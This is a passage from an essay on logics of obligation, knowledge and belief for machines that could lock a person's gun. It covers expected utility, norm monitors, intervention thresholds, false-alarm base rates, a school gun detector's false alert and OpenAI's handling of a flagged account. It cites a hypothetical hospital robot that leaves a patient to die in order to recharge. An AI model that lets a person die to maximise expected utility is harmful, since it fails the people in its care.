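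E(α) = [f(w₁) + … + f(wₙ)] / n

Agent h ought to do α under condition φ, or O(α | φ), if two things are true:

- h can do α, and φ is true afterwards;
- E(α) is at least as great as E(β) for every alternative β.

If we value each outcome by the number of lives saved, blocking either shaft scores (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and blocking neither scores (9 + 9)/2 = 9, so we ought to block neither.

In the case of the possible toy gun, suppose the outcome is worth 10 if nobody dies, 6 if only an attacker dies, and 0 if an innocent person dies. If the man fires, the outcome is worth 6 if the gun is real and 0 if it is a toy, which averages 3. If he holds fire, the outcome is worth 0 if the gun is real, because he dies, and 10 if it is a toy, which averages 5. So he ought to hold fire.

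But this average treats a real gun and a toy as equally likely. If the probability of a real gun is 0.9, firing scores 5.4 and holding fire scores 1, so he ought to fire. The result can also depend on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose we list "a real pistol", "a real revolver" and "a toy" as three worlds. Firing now scores 4 and holding fire 3.3, so his duty has reversed although nobody has learned anything. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, define belief with probabilities, and a supervising machine would need something like this.

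Ties are also a problem for the logic. In the €5 version of Horty's puzzle, all three choices average 5, so the logic implies that the man ought to bet on heads, ought to bet on tails and ought not to bet. Whatever he does, he breaks two of these obligations. Cignarale accepts that obligations can conflict, and suggests adding permissions and prohibitions later. Until then, a machine that blocks forbidden acts could not use the logic, because it must be able to conclude that any of the tied choices is allowed.

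### Duties that begin with being told

In an example by Pacuit and colleagues, a doctor named Uma has a neighbour, Sam, who is ill. Uma does not know this, so she has no duty yet to treat him. She acquires that duty when Sam's daughter Ann tells her he is ill.

Their model distinguishes the events that have happened from the events that a person has seen. They call an act *good* if every best possible continuation of what has happened includes it, and write G(a). They leave it to an ethicist or a court to decide which continuations are best. There are then three notions to keep apart:

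- G(a): the act is good, whether or not the person knows it.
- K G(a): the person knows that it is good, and so has a knowledge-based obligation to do it.
- B G(a): the person justifiably believes that it is good, and so has a default obligation, which new information can remove.

Treating Sam was good before Ann arrived, but Uma was not yet obligated to do it. Ann was obligated to tell Uma because she knew that telling her was good.

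In another of their examples, Uma is about to give a patient the drug that usually works best. She does not know that he is allergic to it, but a nurse, Rebecca, does. Uma has a default obligation to give the drug, and Rebecca has an obligation to tell her about the allergy. Cignarale puts numbers on a version with two nurses. The usual drug scores 100 without the allergy and 0 with it, while the alternative scores 40 either way. The nurse who does not know averages 50 for the usual drug and ought to give it. The nurse who knows scores it at 0. (As before, these figures treat the allergy as a coin toss. The alternative becomes the better choice for the uninformed nurse only if the chance of an allergy exceeds 60 per cent.)

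A machine that can see the toy gun is in Rebecca's position. It can tell the man what it sees, so it doesn't have to either let him fire or treat him as a wrongdoer. If he learns that the gun is a toy, he has a duty to hold fire that he did not have before. However, Uma can rely on Ann's word only because the model contains no history in which Ann lies, whereas a man who thinks a gun is pointed at him might not trust a voice from his own weapon.

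Tying duties to knowledge can also excuse too much. Pacuit and colleagues apply their theory to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when, on the account they quote, at least 38 people heard or saw part of the attack. Everyone knew that somebody should call the police, but in some of the best ways events could have continued, someone else called. On their theory, therefore, no individual had even a default obligation to call, although the witnesses had one as a group. This may explain why people did nothing, but many readers will think that each witness ought to have called. The guards in the El Paso scenario could fail in the same way if each assumed that another had alerted the Rangers.

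Someone could also avoid duties by deliberately not finding things out. Pacuit and colleagues therefore say that a hospital cannot plead ignorance when one of its patients has a heart attack, because it ought to know her condition at all times. However, their logic does not yet cover a duty to know.

### Knowing which plans are lawful

So far, the man has known the code and lacked only facts, but he may also be unable to tell which courses of action the code allows. *A Deontic Logic of Knowingly Complying* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a fire in an office building. Under the rules, people must sound the alarm, leave by the stairs or a ramp, and call the fire brigade. They must not use the lift, which may trap them. One worker has taken a safety course and knows that the stairs and the ramp are allowed and the lift is not. Another thinks every way out is equally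 good.

Let N be the set of lawful plans, and let U(i) contain the groups of plans that agent i cannot tell apart. Agent i knowingly complies in reaching goal φ from situation ψ, or Kcᵢ(ψ, φ), if U(i) contains some group Π such that:

1. every plan in Π is lawful, so Π ⊆ N;
2. whenever ψ is true, i can carry out every plan in Π without getting stuck partway;
3. every plan in Π always leads from ψ to φ.

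(Π must also contain at least one plan. The published definition omits this, and read literally an empty group would meet all three conditions for anyone.)

The trained worker knowingly complies because she has a group containing only the stairs and the ramp. The untrained worker has a single group that includes the lift, so he fails condition 1 even if he happens to take the stairs.

Despite its name, the formula describes what someone is able to do, not what she does. It is still true of the trained worker while she rides in the lift. To judge her conduct, a machine would also have to know which plan she is following. It could then check whether every plan she cannot distinguish from it is lawful.

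Even this extension is too strict for self-defence. A defender who cannot tell a real gun from a toy cannot tell lawful defence from killing a harmless person. Even if the gun were real, he would not knowingly comply unless something showed him it was real, such as the attacker firing it. Condition 2 is also demanding, since few plans in a gunfight are certain to work.

The logic has a practical advantage over some stit logics, which are undecidable. A machine can always determine whether a formula in the logic is consistent, and this problem is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic.

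### Degrees of guilty mind

To convict someone of a crime, most legal systems require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, as well as a guilty act. American law distinguishes acting purposefully, knowingly, recklessly and negligently, in decreasing order of blame. Under strict liability, the person's state of mind does not matter.

Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of ‘Mens Rea’*, expresses all of these except purpose in a version of stit logic where acts take effect at the next moment. The act must first be voluntary. A man thrown off a building may kill the person he lands on, but he had no choice. Broersen also excuses a train passenger who infects his neighbour with a fatal disease he does not know he has. The passenger could have sat elsewhere, but he did not know he was infecting anyone.

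The duties then share the form □(X → [h]V), where □ means "whatever h chooses now" and V means that a violation has occurred. He brings about a violation if condition X is true of his act. Let φ be the outcome he must ensure, for example, that he shoots no innocent person.

| Degree | Condition X | What a supervisor must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | ¬[h]φ: he does not guarantee φ | what his act could lead to |
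| Negligence | the same | also, what a reasonable person would have foreseen |
| Recklessness | ¬K[h]φ: he does not knowingly guarantee φ | whether he knew that his act was safe |
| Between recklessness and knowledge | K¬[h]φ: he knows that he does not guarantee φ | whether he knew that it was unsafe |
| Knowledge | K[h]¬φ: he knows that he guarantees the opposite | whether he was certain of the harm |
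| Purpose | no formula | what he was aiming at |

The machine needs to know the man's intention only to establish purpose. To establish recklessness or knowledge, it needs to know what he knew, which neither of the gun proposal's two requirements includes. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022) later added belief and intention to this kind of logic in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*.

The formula for recklessness covers too many people. The train passenger meets it because he did not know that his neighbour would stay healthy, even though he never thought about the disease. Nobody can simply be unaware of a risk in this logic, because it assumes that anyone who does not know something knows that he does not know it. The formula also makes recklessness broader than strict liability, which is supposed to allow the fewest excuses. If a man fires a gun without checking it and it turns out to be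 empty, he has guaranteed that he shoots nobody, but not knowingly, so he is liable for recklessness but not under strict liability.

Broersen describes recklessness in words as doing something one knows does not exclude an unlawful outcome. This fits K¬[h]φ better, but that condition is too narrow. A man who fires through a closed door, with no idea whether anyone is behind it, does not *know* that his shot is unsafe, because the room may be empty. To distinguish him from the train passenger, a machine would need to know how likely each thought the harm was.

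"Knowledge" is narrow too, because it requires an act that guarantees the harm. The long-range assassin does not meet it, even if he hits.

In all these formulas, the man may bring about V without realising it, so ignorance of the law is no excuse. Broersen also gives versions with K[h]V in place of [h]V, in which the man knows he is committing a violation. To apply these versions, the machine must know whether he knows the code.

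### Four shots

An act can be wrong or not on the facts, and wrong or not on the person's information. Four shots illustrate the combinations:

- **Attack** (wrong on both): the man shoots, at point-blank range, someone he knows to be harmless.
- **Toy** (wrong only on the facts): he shoots someone who is pointing a realistic toy gun at him.
- **Door** (wrong only on his information): he fires through a closed door for fun, without knowing whether anyone is behind it. Nobody is.
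- **Defence** (wrong on neither): he shoots an attacker who has already fired at him and is about to fire again.

The table shows what a machine that knows all the facts, including what the man knows, should conclude under each theory. It uses the values given earlier for deaths and ignores damage to the door.

| Theory | Attack | Toy | Door | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective ought | wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
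| Subjective ought | wrong | not wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| Knowledge-based obligation | wrong | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Knowingly complying, applied to the plan he follows | unlawful, and he could tell | unlawful, but he could not tell | lawful by luck | knowingly complies, if he knows the law |
| Broersen's degrees | knowing violation | strict liability, and recklessness as published | recklessness as published | no violation |
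| Deontic Action Model Logic | wrong | wrong at equal odds, but not if the gun is probably real | wrong | not wrong |

Under knowledge-based obligation, the man may shoot through the door because the room is empty. Firing would harm no one, so holding fire is not the only best option. He cannot know that it is, because a person can only know what is true.

The toy gun case matters most for a machine that can lock the man's gun. If the machine sees that the other person's gun is a toy but follows the subjective ought, it lets the man kill a harmless person because he does not know what it knows. It would do better to lock his gun, just as a bystander who knew about the toy might grab his arm. Locking the gun need not imply that he is to blame. A court deciding whether to punish him should instead consider what he knew. But the machine has only its own information, so if its camera cannot distinguish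 the toy from a real gun either, it cannot apply the objective ought any better than he can.

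## When can an observer know that a rule has been broken?

No amount of reasoning helps a camera that records the same image for a toy gun and a real one. Computer scientists describe this limit by applying the possible-worlds account of knowledge, under which Zoe knows about the hen but not the dog, to whole courses of events. For a monitor m, a time t and a course of events r:

An observer m knows at time t in a course of events r that φ is true, written K(m, t, φ), if and only if φ is true at t in every course of events that has given m the same observations as r up to t.

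The definition concerns the information a monitor has, whether or not the monitor uses it. Lomuscio and Sergot's *Extending interpreted systems with some deontic concepts* compares this to cryptography, where what matters is whether someone has enough information to decipher a message, even if they haven't yet done so. A faster processor would not give a monitor information it lacks.

### Two courses of events that look the same

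Suppose that the monitor makes the same observations in r and r′ up to time t. Let V mean that someone has broken the rule, and suppose V is true in r but false in r′.

1. The monitor knows V in r only if V is true in every course of events that looks like r.
2. r′ looks like r, and V is false in r′.
3. So in r the monitor does not know that someone has broken the rule.
4. For the same reason, in r′ it does not know that nobody has.

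Some rules mention intention, such as a rule that nobody may aim a gun at a person he intends to kill. An attacker in the car park breaks this rule as soon as he raises his gun, but a defender who only wants to stop the other person does not. If the camera records the same scene in both cases, the machine cannot know whether the rule has been broken.

An attacker's behaviour and a defender's may diverge later, when the other person backs away and the man follows. In the earlier example, this raised the estimated probability of attack to 0.84. But the machine can *know* that he is an attacker only if no defender could possibly follow too, so one possible case in which a frightened defender follows is enough to rule out knowledge. If some possible defender matches everything an attacker might do or say, the machine will never know, even after the shot.

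Whoever builds the model decides which courses of events are possible. If an engineer leaves out frightened defenders, the machine "knows" that the man who follows is an attacker, but only relative to its model.

### Which rules can a monitor check?

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this reasoning into a test for monitors. They define a norm as a set of allowed courses of events. A monitor assigns to each course r a set m(r), which contains every course that it thinks may be the actual one. It then returns one of three verdicts:

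- **violation**, if every course in m(r) breaks the norm;
- **compliance**, if every course in m(r) obeys it;
- **indifference**, if m(r) contains some of each.

A monitor that has seen only the raised gun returns indifference. A monitor can also be wrong, because a noisy camera may lead it to exclude what is actually happening. Bulling and colleagues call a monitor correct if m(r) always includes r. A correct monitor may miss violations, but it never reports one that did not occur.

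A monitor is sufficient for a norm if it detects all violations and nothing else. A monitor built from yes-or-no observations is provably sufficient exactly when it never groups a forbidden course of events with an allowed one. A program can check this condition before anyone installs the monitor, although the check may take very long for a large model.

Two monitors can detect more violations together than either can alone, because together they can rule out every possibility that either one can rule out. In one of Bulling and colleagues' examples, a norm requires exactly one of two statements to be true. Suppose the statements are "the front door is open" and "the back door is open". Someone who watches only the front door can never detect a violation, since the norm also depends on the back door. Two people who watch one door each and share what they see can detect every violation.

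The AIs guarding the Rangers' guns could pool their observations in the same way, which would help if only one of them had seen the attacker's knife. Pooling would not help them distinguish two courses of events that look the same to every AI, because their combined observations would also be the same.

Bulling and colleagues point out that every norm they can express has a sufficient monitor, namely one that observes whether the norm is true. For a speed limit, this is a device that measures speed. For the rule about aiming, it would be a device that detects whether the man intends to kill, which the machine lacked.

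### Replacing the rule

If nobody can improve the monitor, a lawmaker can change the rule. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives the example of a road with a 60 mph speed limit. Cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph, and the camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. It can identify a car doing 80 as a violation, but it cannot distinguish a legal 60 from an illegal 70.

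They look for a substitute that the camera can always check and that nobody can break without also breaking the original rule. This ensures that the substitute never punishes anyone unfairly. Of all such rules, the best is the one that misses the fewest violations, which here is a limit of 70. (The paper's worked example prints the formula for speeds above 70 instead, but this contradicts its own definition.)

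A lawmaker who wants to catch every violation must instead forbid everything that might be one. A car doing 60 gives the same reading of "70 or less" as a car doing 70, so this stricter rule also forbids driving at 60.

| Speed | Original rule | Lenient substitute | Strict substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | allowed | allowed | **forbidden** |
| 70 | forbidden | **allowed** | forbidden |
| 80 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

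The lenient substitute misses drivers doing 70, and the strict one makes it illegal to use the road.

The same method works for any prohibition. We group together cases that the monitor cannot tell apart. The lenient substitute forbids a group if every case in it breaks the original rule, while the strict substitute forbids a group if at least one case does.

This causes a problem for the rule against aiming at someone you intend to kill. If a defender might do anything an attacker might do, no group contains only attackers, so the best lenient substitute forbids nothing. The strict substitute forbids everything an attacker might do, including raising a gun, so defenders may not raise one either.

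A compromise leads to both kinds of mistake. In 1,000 confrontations with the invented probabilities from the earlier example, 200 of the men are attackers and 800 are defenders. On average, 180 attackers and 480 defenders raise their guns. If the other person then backs away, 126 of these attackers and 24 of these defenders follow them.

| The machine locks the gun of | Attackers stopped | Attackers missed | Defenders stopped |
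|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| anyone who raises a gun and follows | 126 | 54 | 24 |
| anyone who raises a gun | 180 | 0 | 480 |

These figures assume that the rule does not change what people do. Alechina and colleagues note that agents who reason about norms need to know which ones are in force before they decide whether to comply. A driver who learns about the camera can do 70 without being caught, just as an attacker can escape detection by not following.

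Alechina and colleagues also require a substitute to work in every system that fits the known background facts, so that it does not rely on coincidences. If every attacker so far has worn a hood, a ban on hoods would fit the records, but it would fail if a defender wore one.

### Knowledge on an assumption

A gun's AI might learn what is happening from a camera on a lamp-post. If the camera can fail, the AI does not strictly know that the camera's reports are true. But it knows this on the assumption that the camera is working. Lomuscio and Sergot's *Deontic Interpreted Systems* adds an operator for this kind of knowledge.

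They describe the whole system by a global state, which combines the state of the environment with a local state for each agent. An agent's local state contains all the information it has. Each agent's local states are either green, meaning that it is functioning as it should, or red, meaning that it is not. For agents i and j:

| Formula | True when φ is true in every global state |
|---|---|
| Oⱼ φ | in which j is green |
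| Kᵢ φ | that looks the same to i as the actual one |
| K̂ᵢʲ φ | that looks the same to i as the actual one *and* in which j is green |

The third formula means that i knows φ on the assumption that j is functioning correctly. It is equivalent to Kᵢ(gⱼ → φ), where gⱼ means that j is green.

Suppose the gun's AI, m, receives only the report of a camera, c, and there are three possible states:

| State | The other person is | The camera reports | Camera |
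|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | armed | "armed" | green |
| 2 | unarmed | "armed" | red |
| 3 | unarmed | "unarmed" | green |

In state 1, the AI does not know that the other person is armed, because state 2, in which he is unarmed, looks the same to it. It does know this on the assumption that the camera is working, because that assumption rules out state 2. But unlike K, the new operator does not guarantee truth, because in state 2 the AI also "knows" on this assumption that the other person is armed.

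In Lomuscio and Sergot's example, a sender transmits one bit, a 0 or a 1, over a line that may lose messages. The receiver should acknowledge the bit once it arrives. When the sender gets an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit. But if a faulty receiver might acknowledge a bit it has not received, the sender knows this only on the assumption that the receiver is functioning correctly.

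They then add a controller that blocks false acknowledgements, so the sender can rely on the controller instead of the receiver. The controller resembles a supervising machine because it stops forbidden acts without access to the receiver's internal state. But an acknowledgement is false when the bit has not arrived, which the controller can presumably detect by watching the line. It does not need to know why the receiver sent the message, whereas a gun guard that enforces double effect must know why the man is shooting.

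The machine could also assume that the *man* is functioning correctly, meaning that he obeys the code. It would then conclude from the raised gun that he is a defender. This is a kind of presumption of innocence, but it cannot help the machine detect a violation. If every state that fits the evidence is red for the man, the assumption rules them all out. The machine then "knows" every statement, even contradictions, because no state is left in which a statement could be false. This happens exactly when the machine already knows, without the assumption, that he has broken the code.

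Lomuscio and Sergot suggest that green and red could instead mark normal and exceptional states. If we classify panic as exceptional, the machine knows that someone who follows the man is an attacker, on the assumption that the man is in a normal state. But people often panic when someone is trying to kill them, so this assumption is least reliable for the people the machine ought to protect.

### Ought the machine to know?

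The gun proposal requires a machine to be able to know what a person intends. A lawmaker might go further and say that it *ought* to know when someone is about to commit murder. In standard deontic logic, this sensible demand has an absurd consequence, which Lennart Åqvist pointed out in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation* illustrates it with a guard at a bank. Let r mean that a robbery is under way, and let K mean that the guard knows:

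1. r: a robbery is under way.
2. O(Kr): the guard ought to know that a robbery is under way.
3. Kr → r: whatever he knows is true.
4. O(Kr) → Or: from 3, because the logic makes anything that follows from an obligatory statement obligatory too.
5. Or: a robbery *ought* to be under way, from 2 and 4.

Nobody should be robbing the bank, so O(¬r) is also true, but O(r) and O(¬r) cannot both be true in this logic. Likewise, if the machine ought to know that the man intends to murder someone, the logic implies that he ought to intend it.

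In *Need to Know*, Hulstijn proposes replacing "knows that" with "knows the answer to a question", so the guard ought to know *whether* a robbery is under way. The simplest formula for this is O(Kr ∨ K¬r), which does not imply that there ought to be a robbery. The gun proposal's two requirements, with their bracketed negations, already have this form.

In standard deontic logic, though, the simple formula leaves a smaller problem. There ought to be no robbery, and the guard ought to know whether there is one. It follows that he ought to know that there is *no* robbery, even when one is happening.

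Li argues in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics* that nobody can have a duty to know something false, because people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. Adding this principle to the logic in the obvious way, as O(Kp) → p, makes it impossible to violate a duty to know if anyone who knows p also knows that they know it. O(Kp) then implies O(KKp), which by the new principle implies Kp, so everyone already knows whatever they ought to know.

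In *On the Sick Father, the Repentant Sinner, and Other Problems*, Li avoids both difficulties by analysing knowledge as true belief and taking the truth out of the scope of "ought", an idea from Hilpinen (2019). "The guard ought to know that a robbery is under way" then means that there is a robbery and that he ought to believe there is, which does not imply that there ought to be one. However, in the ideal situation of Li's own example, the guard believes there is a robbery when there is none. A supervising machine could also meet this duty with a lucky guess, unless the duty requires good grounds for the belief. Hilpinen's version requires "epistemically satisfactory belief", which is closer to what we want from a machine that can lock a gun.

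Another repair uses the conditional duties that solved Chisholm's puzzle. In the best situations in which a robbery is under way, the guard knows about it, so O(Kr | r) is true. The logic still yields O(r | r), but this means only that a robbery is under way in the best situations in which a robbery is under way. Åqvist's own solution, in *Deontic Tense Logic With Historical Necessity, Frame Constants* (2014), uses time and what is already settled.

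None of these solutions lets the machine distinguish cases that look the same to it. If a duty requires the ability to fulfil it, a machine that sees only the raised gun has no duty to know whether the man is an attacker. It could still have a duty to look more closely, for example by checking a second camera or asking the man to step back. DCEC can express that duty but not a duty to know, because its obligations cover only actions.

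## How sure must the machine be before it intervenes?

Suppose the machine has checked a second camera and told the man in the car park to step back, but he keeps following the other person. With the invented numbers used earlier, the probability that he is an attacker is now 0.84. This falls short of knowledge, but under the gun proposal the machine can also act on belief. The difference hardly matters for a machine that only watches, but a machine that can lock the gun will lock it if belief is enough and leave it unlocked if knowledge is required.

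Deleting "believe" from the requirement would not help much. If knowledge means ruling out every alternative, the machine would almost never act. Bringsjord and colleagues use a looser account in their 2024 paper on uncertain reasoning, where knowledge is justified true belief and comes in degrees. On that account, a machine can know from imperfect evidence that the man is an attacker, provided that he is one. But it can check whether he is one only against the same evidence, so it will treat a well-supported mistake exactly like knowledge. An engineer can therefore only decide how strong the evidence has to be.

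### Degrees of belief

In the version of DCEC behind the gun simulations, an agent either believes something or does not. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, added degrees in the same year that they automated double effect. They took them from Roderick Chisholm, the philosopher who devised the puzzle about Jones and his neighbours. Chisholm compared three attitudes a person can take to a statement φ: believing it, believing its negation, and withholding judgment. This gives five levels:

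1. **Acceptable:** withholding judgment is not more reasonable than believing φ.
2. **Some presumption in favour:** believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ.
3. **Beyond reasonable doubt:** believing φ is more reasonable than withholding judgment.
4. **Evident:** φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and the agent is certain of anything that it would be more reasonable to believe.
5. **Certain:** φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable to believe.

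Chisholm never defined "more reasonable". When two statements both have probabilities, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare those. Otherwise they prefer the statement with the easier proof or, if a proof is missing, the one that needs the smaller change to the premises. In their example, a detective knows that either Alice or Bob committed a murder, that the killer owned a certain gun at the time, and that Alice had owned it earlier. He can prove that Alice did it by assuming only that she kept the gun, while proving that Bob did it requires a more complicated assumption, such as a sale. So there is some presumption that Alice is the murderer, and if the detective is certain that the gun never changed hands, her guilt is beyond reasonable doubt.

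The presumption against Alice is a weak basis for disarming anyone, because it depends on which assumption is simpler to state, not on how often people sell guns. Even if most guns of this kind changed hands within a week, the simpler assumption would still count against her.

The system also addresses the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a trillion tickets, it seems reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose. It follows that no ticket will win, yet one certainly will. In the system, the agent believes "some ticket will win" at level 5 and "no ticket will win" only at level 2, and it may not combine beliefs more than two levels apart. This stops the agent from combining the two beliefs into a contradiction, from which it could derive anything. But by one of the system's own theorems, a belief at level 5 is also a belief at level 2. The agent would then have a presumption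 in favour of both statements, which the definition of level 2 rules out. The paradox matters for surveillance because a machine watching a stadium may be nearly sure that any given spectator is harmless and still have good reason to think that one of them is not.

The 2024 system has eleven levels, from −5 to 5, where 0 means that the evidence is evenly balanced. Four of its rules matter here:

- Perception supports a belief only at level 4, because the senses can mislead. (The 2017 rule gave level 5, which the newer system keeps for mathematics.)
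- Testimony supports a belief at level 1, "more likely than not".
- A belief persists until the premises show that the agent no longer holds it. This repairs the DCEC rule under which a machine could never drop a mistake.
- A conclusion is as strong as the weakest belief used to derive it.

The last rule is too generous when a conclusion needs many premises. Suppose a verdict on the man's shot depends on five independent facts, such as who drew first and whether the exit was blocked, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability that all five are true is only 0.59, but the rule gives the verdict the same level as each premise.

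The system's test most similar to the car park case is a simulation in which an AI has to decide whether some men working on an unknown device are a threat. A high-altitude drone sees only the building, and a dust storm blinds a second drone, so at first the AI judges a threat as likely as not. Then a ground robot with radar that sees through walls detects two men around the device, and the AI concludes that a threat is more likely than not. When the dust clears, the second drone sees that the device is a car engine, and the AI concludes that a threat is unlikely. The AI revised its belief sensibly, but if it had been allowed to attack whenever it judged a threat more likely than not, it would have attacked two mechanics before the dust cleared.

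In *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents*, Giancola (2023) argues that levels like these are closer than probabilities to how people reason. In his example, your light has turned green, but a car on your left is accelerating towards its red light. You judge it highly likely that the driver won't stop, so you wait, without calculating anything. But waiting delays you only a few seconds, so you would be right to wait even if you thought the driver was rather unlikely to run the light. How likely a danger must be to justify a precaution depends on the precaution's drawbacks, and the levels contain no information about those.

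### The cost of each mistake

A machine can err by blocking a person who was doing nothing wrong, which causes a loss L_false, or by failing to block a wrongful act, which causes a loss L_miss. Let p be the probability that the act is wrongful.

1. If the machine blocks the act, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false.
2. If it does not, its expected loss is p × L_miss.
3. So blocking is better when (1 − p) × L_false < p × L_miss.
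4. Rearranging, blocking is better when p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

The table applies this to several things a machine might do about a possible shooting. The losses are invented.

| Response | L_false | L_miss | Respond when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person to look at the picture | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Call the police | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Lock the gun | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
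| Lock the gun, if disarming a defender is ten times as bad as missing an attacker | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.91 |

Locking a gun needs far more certainty than locking a car, because locking it by mistake can get a defender killed. If that death is as bad as letting an attacker kill his victim, the machine should lock the gun when the probability that the person is an attacker is 0.84. At the same probability, it should leave the gun unlocked if the defender's death is ten times as bad, in the spirit of William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

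The formula assumes that stopping a wrongful act prevents a loss, but sometimes it causes one. A Ranger who shoots a murderer out of hatred may violate double effect, but a bystander will die if the machine blocks his shot. L_miss is negative here because allowing the shot saves a life, so the machine should not lock the gun even if it is certain of his motive. The formula also needs a value for p, which differs depending on whether a program has proved a good intention or only failed to prove a bad one. A program that reports both results as a pass does not provide that value.

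Waiting is a third option. If the machine waits a second, it may see whether the man follows the other person, but someone may be shot in that time. In the earlier example, seeing him follow raised p from 0.27 to 0.84.

Many people will object to trading one person's life against another's at a fixed rate. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, give the example of a hospital robot that can resuscitate a patient now, but will then be too low on power to reach its charger. If other patients will probably need resuscitation later, the robot may maximise expected utility by leaving this one to die and recharging. Baum and colleagues think people would never trust such a robot. They want explicit principles that forbid some acts whatever their expected utility, and that depend on the facts rather than on the robot's information.

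"Never disarm a person who is defending himself" would be such a principle. But a machine that is 84 per cent sure can't tell whether locking the gun would violate it. If no risk of a violation is acceptable, the machine can never lock a gun. Otherwise, the designer again has to choose a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats it as an open difficulty how to fit such constraints, and the ethics of imposing risks, into a theory of choice under uncertainty. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in 2006 that thresholds also give strange results over several choices. If a machine locks ten guns and is 95 per cent sure each time, each decision may be acceptable on its own, but there is about a 40 per cent chance that the machine has disarmed at least one defender.

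### When the harm is rare

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one encounter in a million is harmful, and a detector catches 99 per cent of harmful encounters and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In 100 million encounters:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 99 of them;
- 99,999,900 are harmless, and it raises about 100,000 false alarms.

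That is about 1,000 false alarms for every true one, so the probability of harm after an alarm is only about 0.001. By the table above, this is enough to have a person look at the picture, but not to call the police or lock a gun. For the probability to reach 0.5, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

A second detector of the same quality would raise the probability to about 0.5, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two cameras looking at the same misleading object in the same bad light are likely to make the same mistake.

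An AI inside a gun has an advantage over a camera in a corridor because it only has to judge people who raise the gun, and a larger share of them are attackers. In the car park example, 20 per cent of the men with guns were attackers, whereas nearly everyone who walks past a school camera is harmless.

Some real systems have come close to the bad case. Raicu's *Don't Just "Do Something." Don't Make Things Worse*, written after the 2022 shooting in Uvalde, Texas, discusses Social Sentinel, a service that scanned social media for threats to schools. It quotes a reporter who repeatedly heard from schools and colleges that 90 to 99 per cent of the service's alerts were false. These figures are impressions, not a measured error rate, but if they are right, acting on an alert made sense only where missing a real threat was at least 9 to 99 times as bad as responding to a false one. Raicu adds that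 people who receive too many false alerts may start to ignore the real ones, a harm the formula leaves out.

### A bag of crisps

In October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He told the local news site The Banner that he ate a bag of Doritos and put the bag in his pocket, and that police then arrived, pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. The school system's gun detector, made by Omnilert, had mistaken the bag for a gun.

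The timeline that the school system gave to The Banner makes the case more interesting than a simple error of vision:

- 7:04 p.m.: the detector sends an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: safety staff review the image and cancel the alert.
- 7:17: the principal reports the alert to a school police officer, who calls the local precinct.
- 7:23: police arrive, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

Reviewers correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, but school staff receive the alerts too, and the principal passed this one on eleven minutes after the cancellation. An alert that should have taken a moment of a reviewer's time ended with police pointing guns at a child. So an engineer who sets a threshold for alerts has to consider what people may do with them as well as what the machine does.

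The detector had misleading evidence about an object and no evidence about a threatening act or an intention. The school system said that "all alerts are based on objects, not individuals". Omnilert and the school system both said the technology had worked as intended. That is fair for the first two minutes, if the detector's job is to pass doubtful images to a person. Because the detector searches images from 7,000 cameras, even a tiny error rate matters. If it checked each camera once a minute for eight hours a day, and a hypothetical 0.1 per cent of those checks gave false alarms, staff would receive more than 3,000 false alarms a day.

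### The account that OpenAI did not report

The opposite mistake is harder to recognise in advance. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia. She had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. In February 2026, according to police, she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself.

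OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company had found no credible or imminent planning. In ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), a spokesperson explains the high threshold by saying that overly broad referrals can cause distress and unintended consequences, which are the harms L_false represents.

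OpenAI had seen her words but, as far as anyone has reported, no weapon and no step towards an attack, so her intention was in doubt. Stories about shootings can come from a novelist, someone with intrusive thoughts or someone planning a murder. OpenAI has not published the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge how clearly they showed what she intended.

OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would report the same account today. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, its new criteria cover users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help review difficult cases. The company also disclosed that she had opened a second account after the ban. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit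 from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

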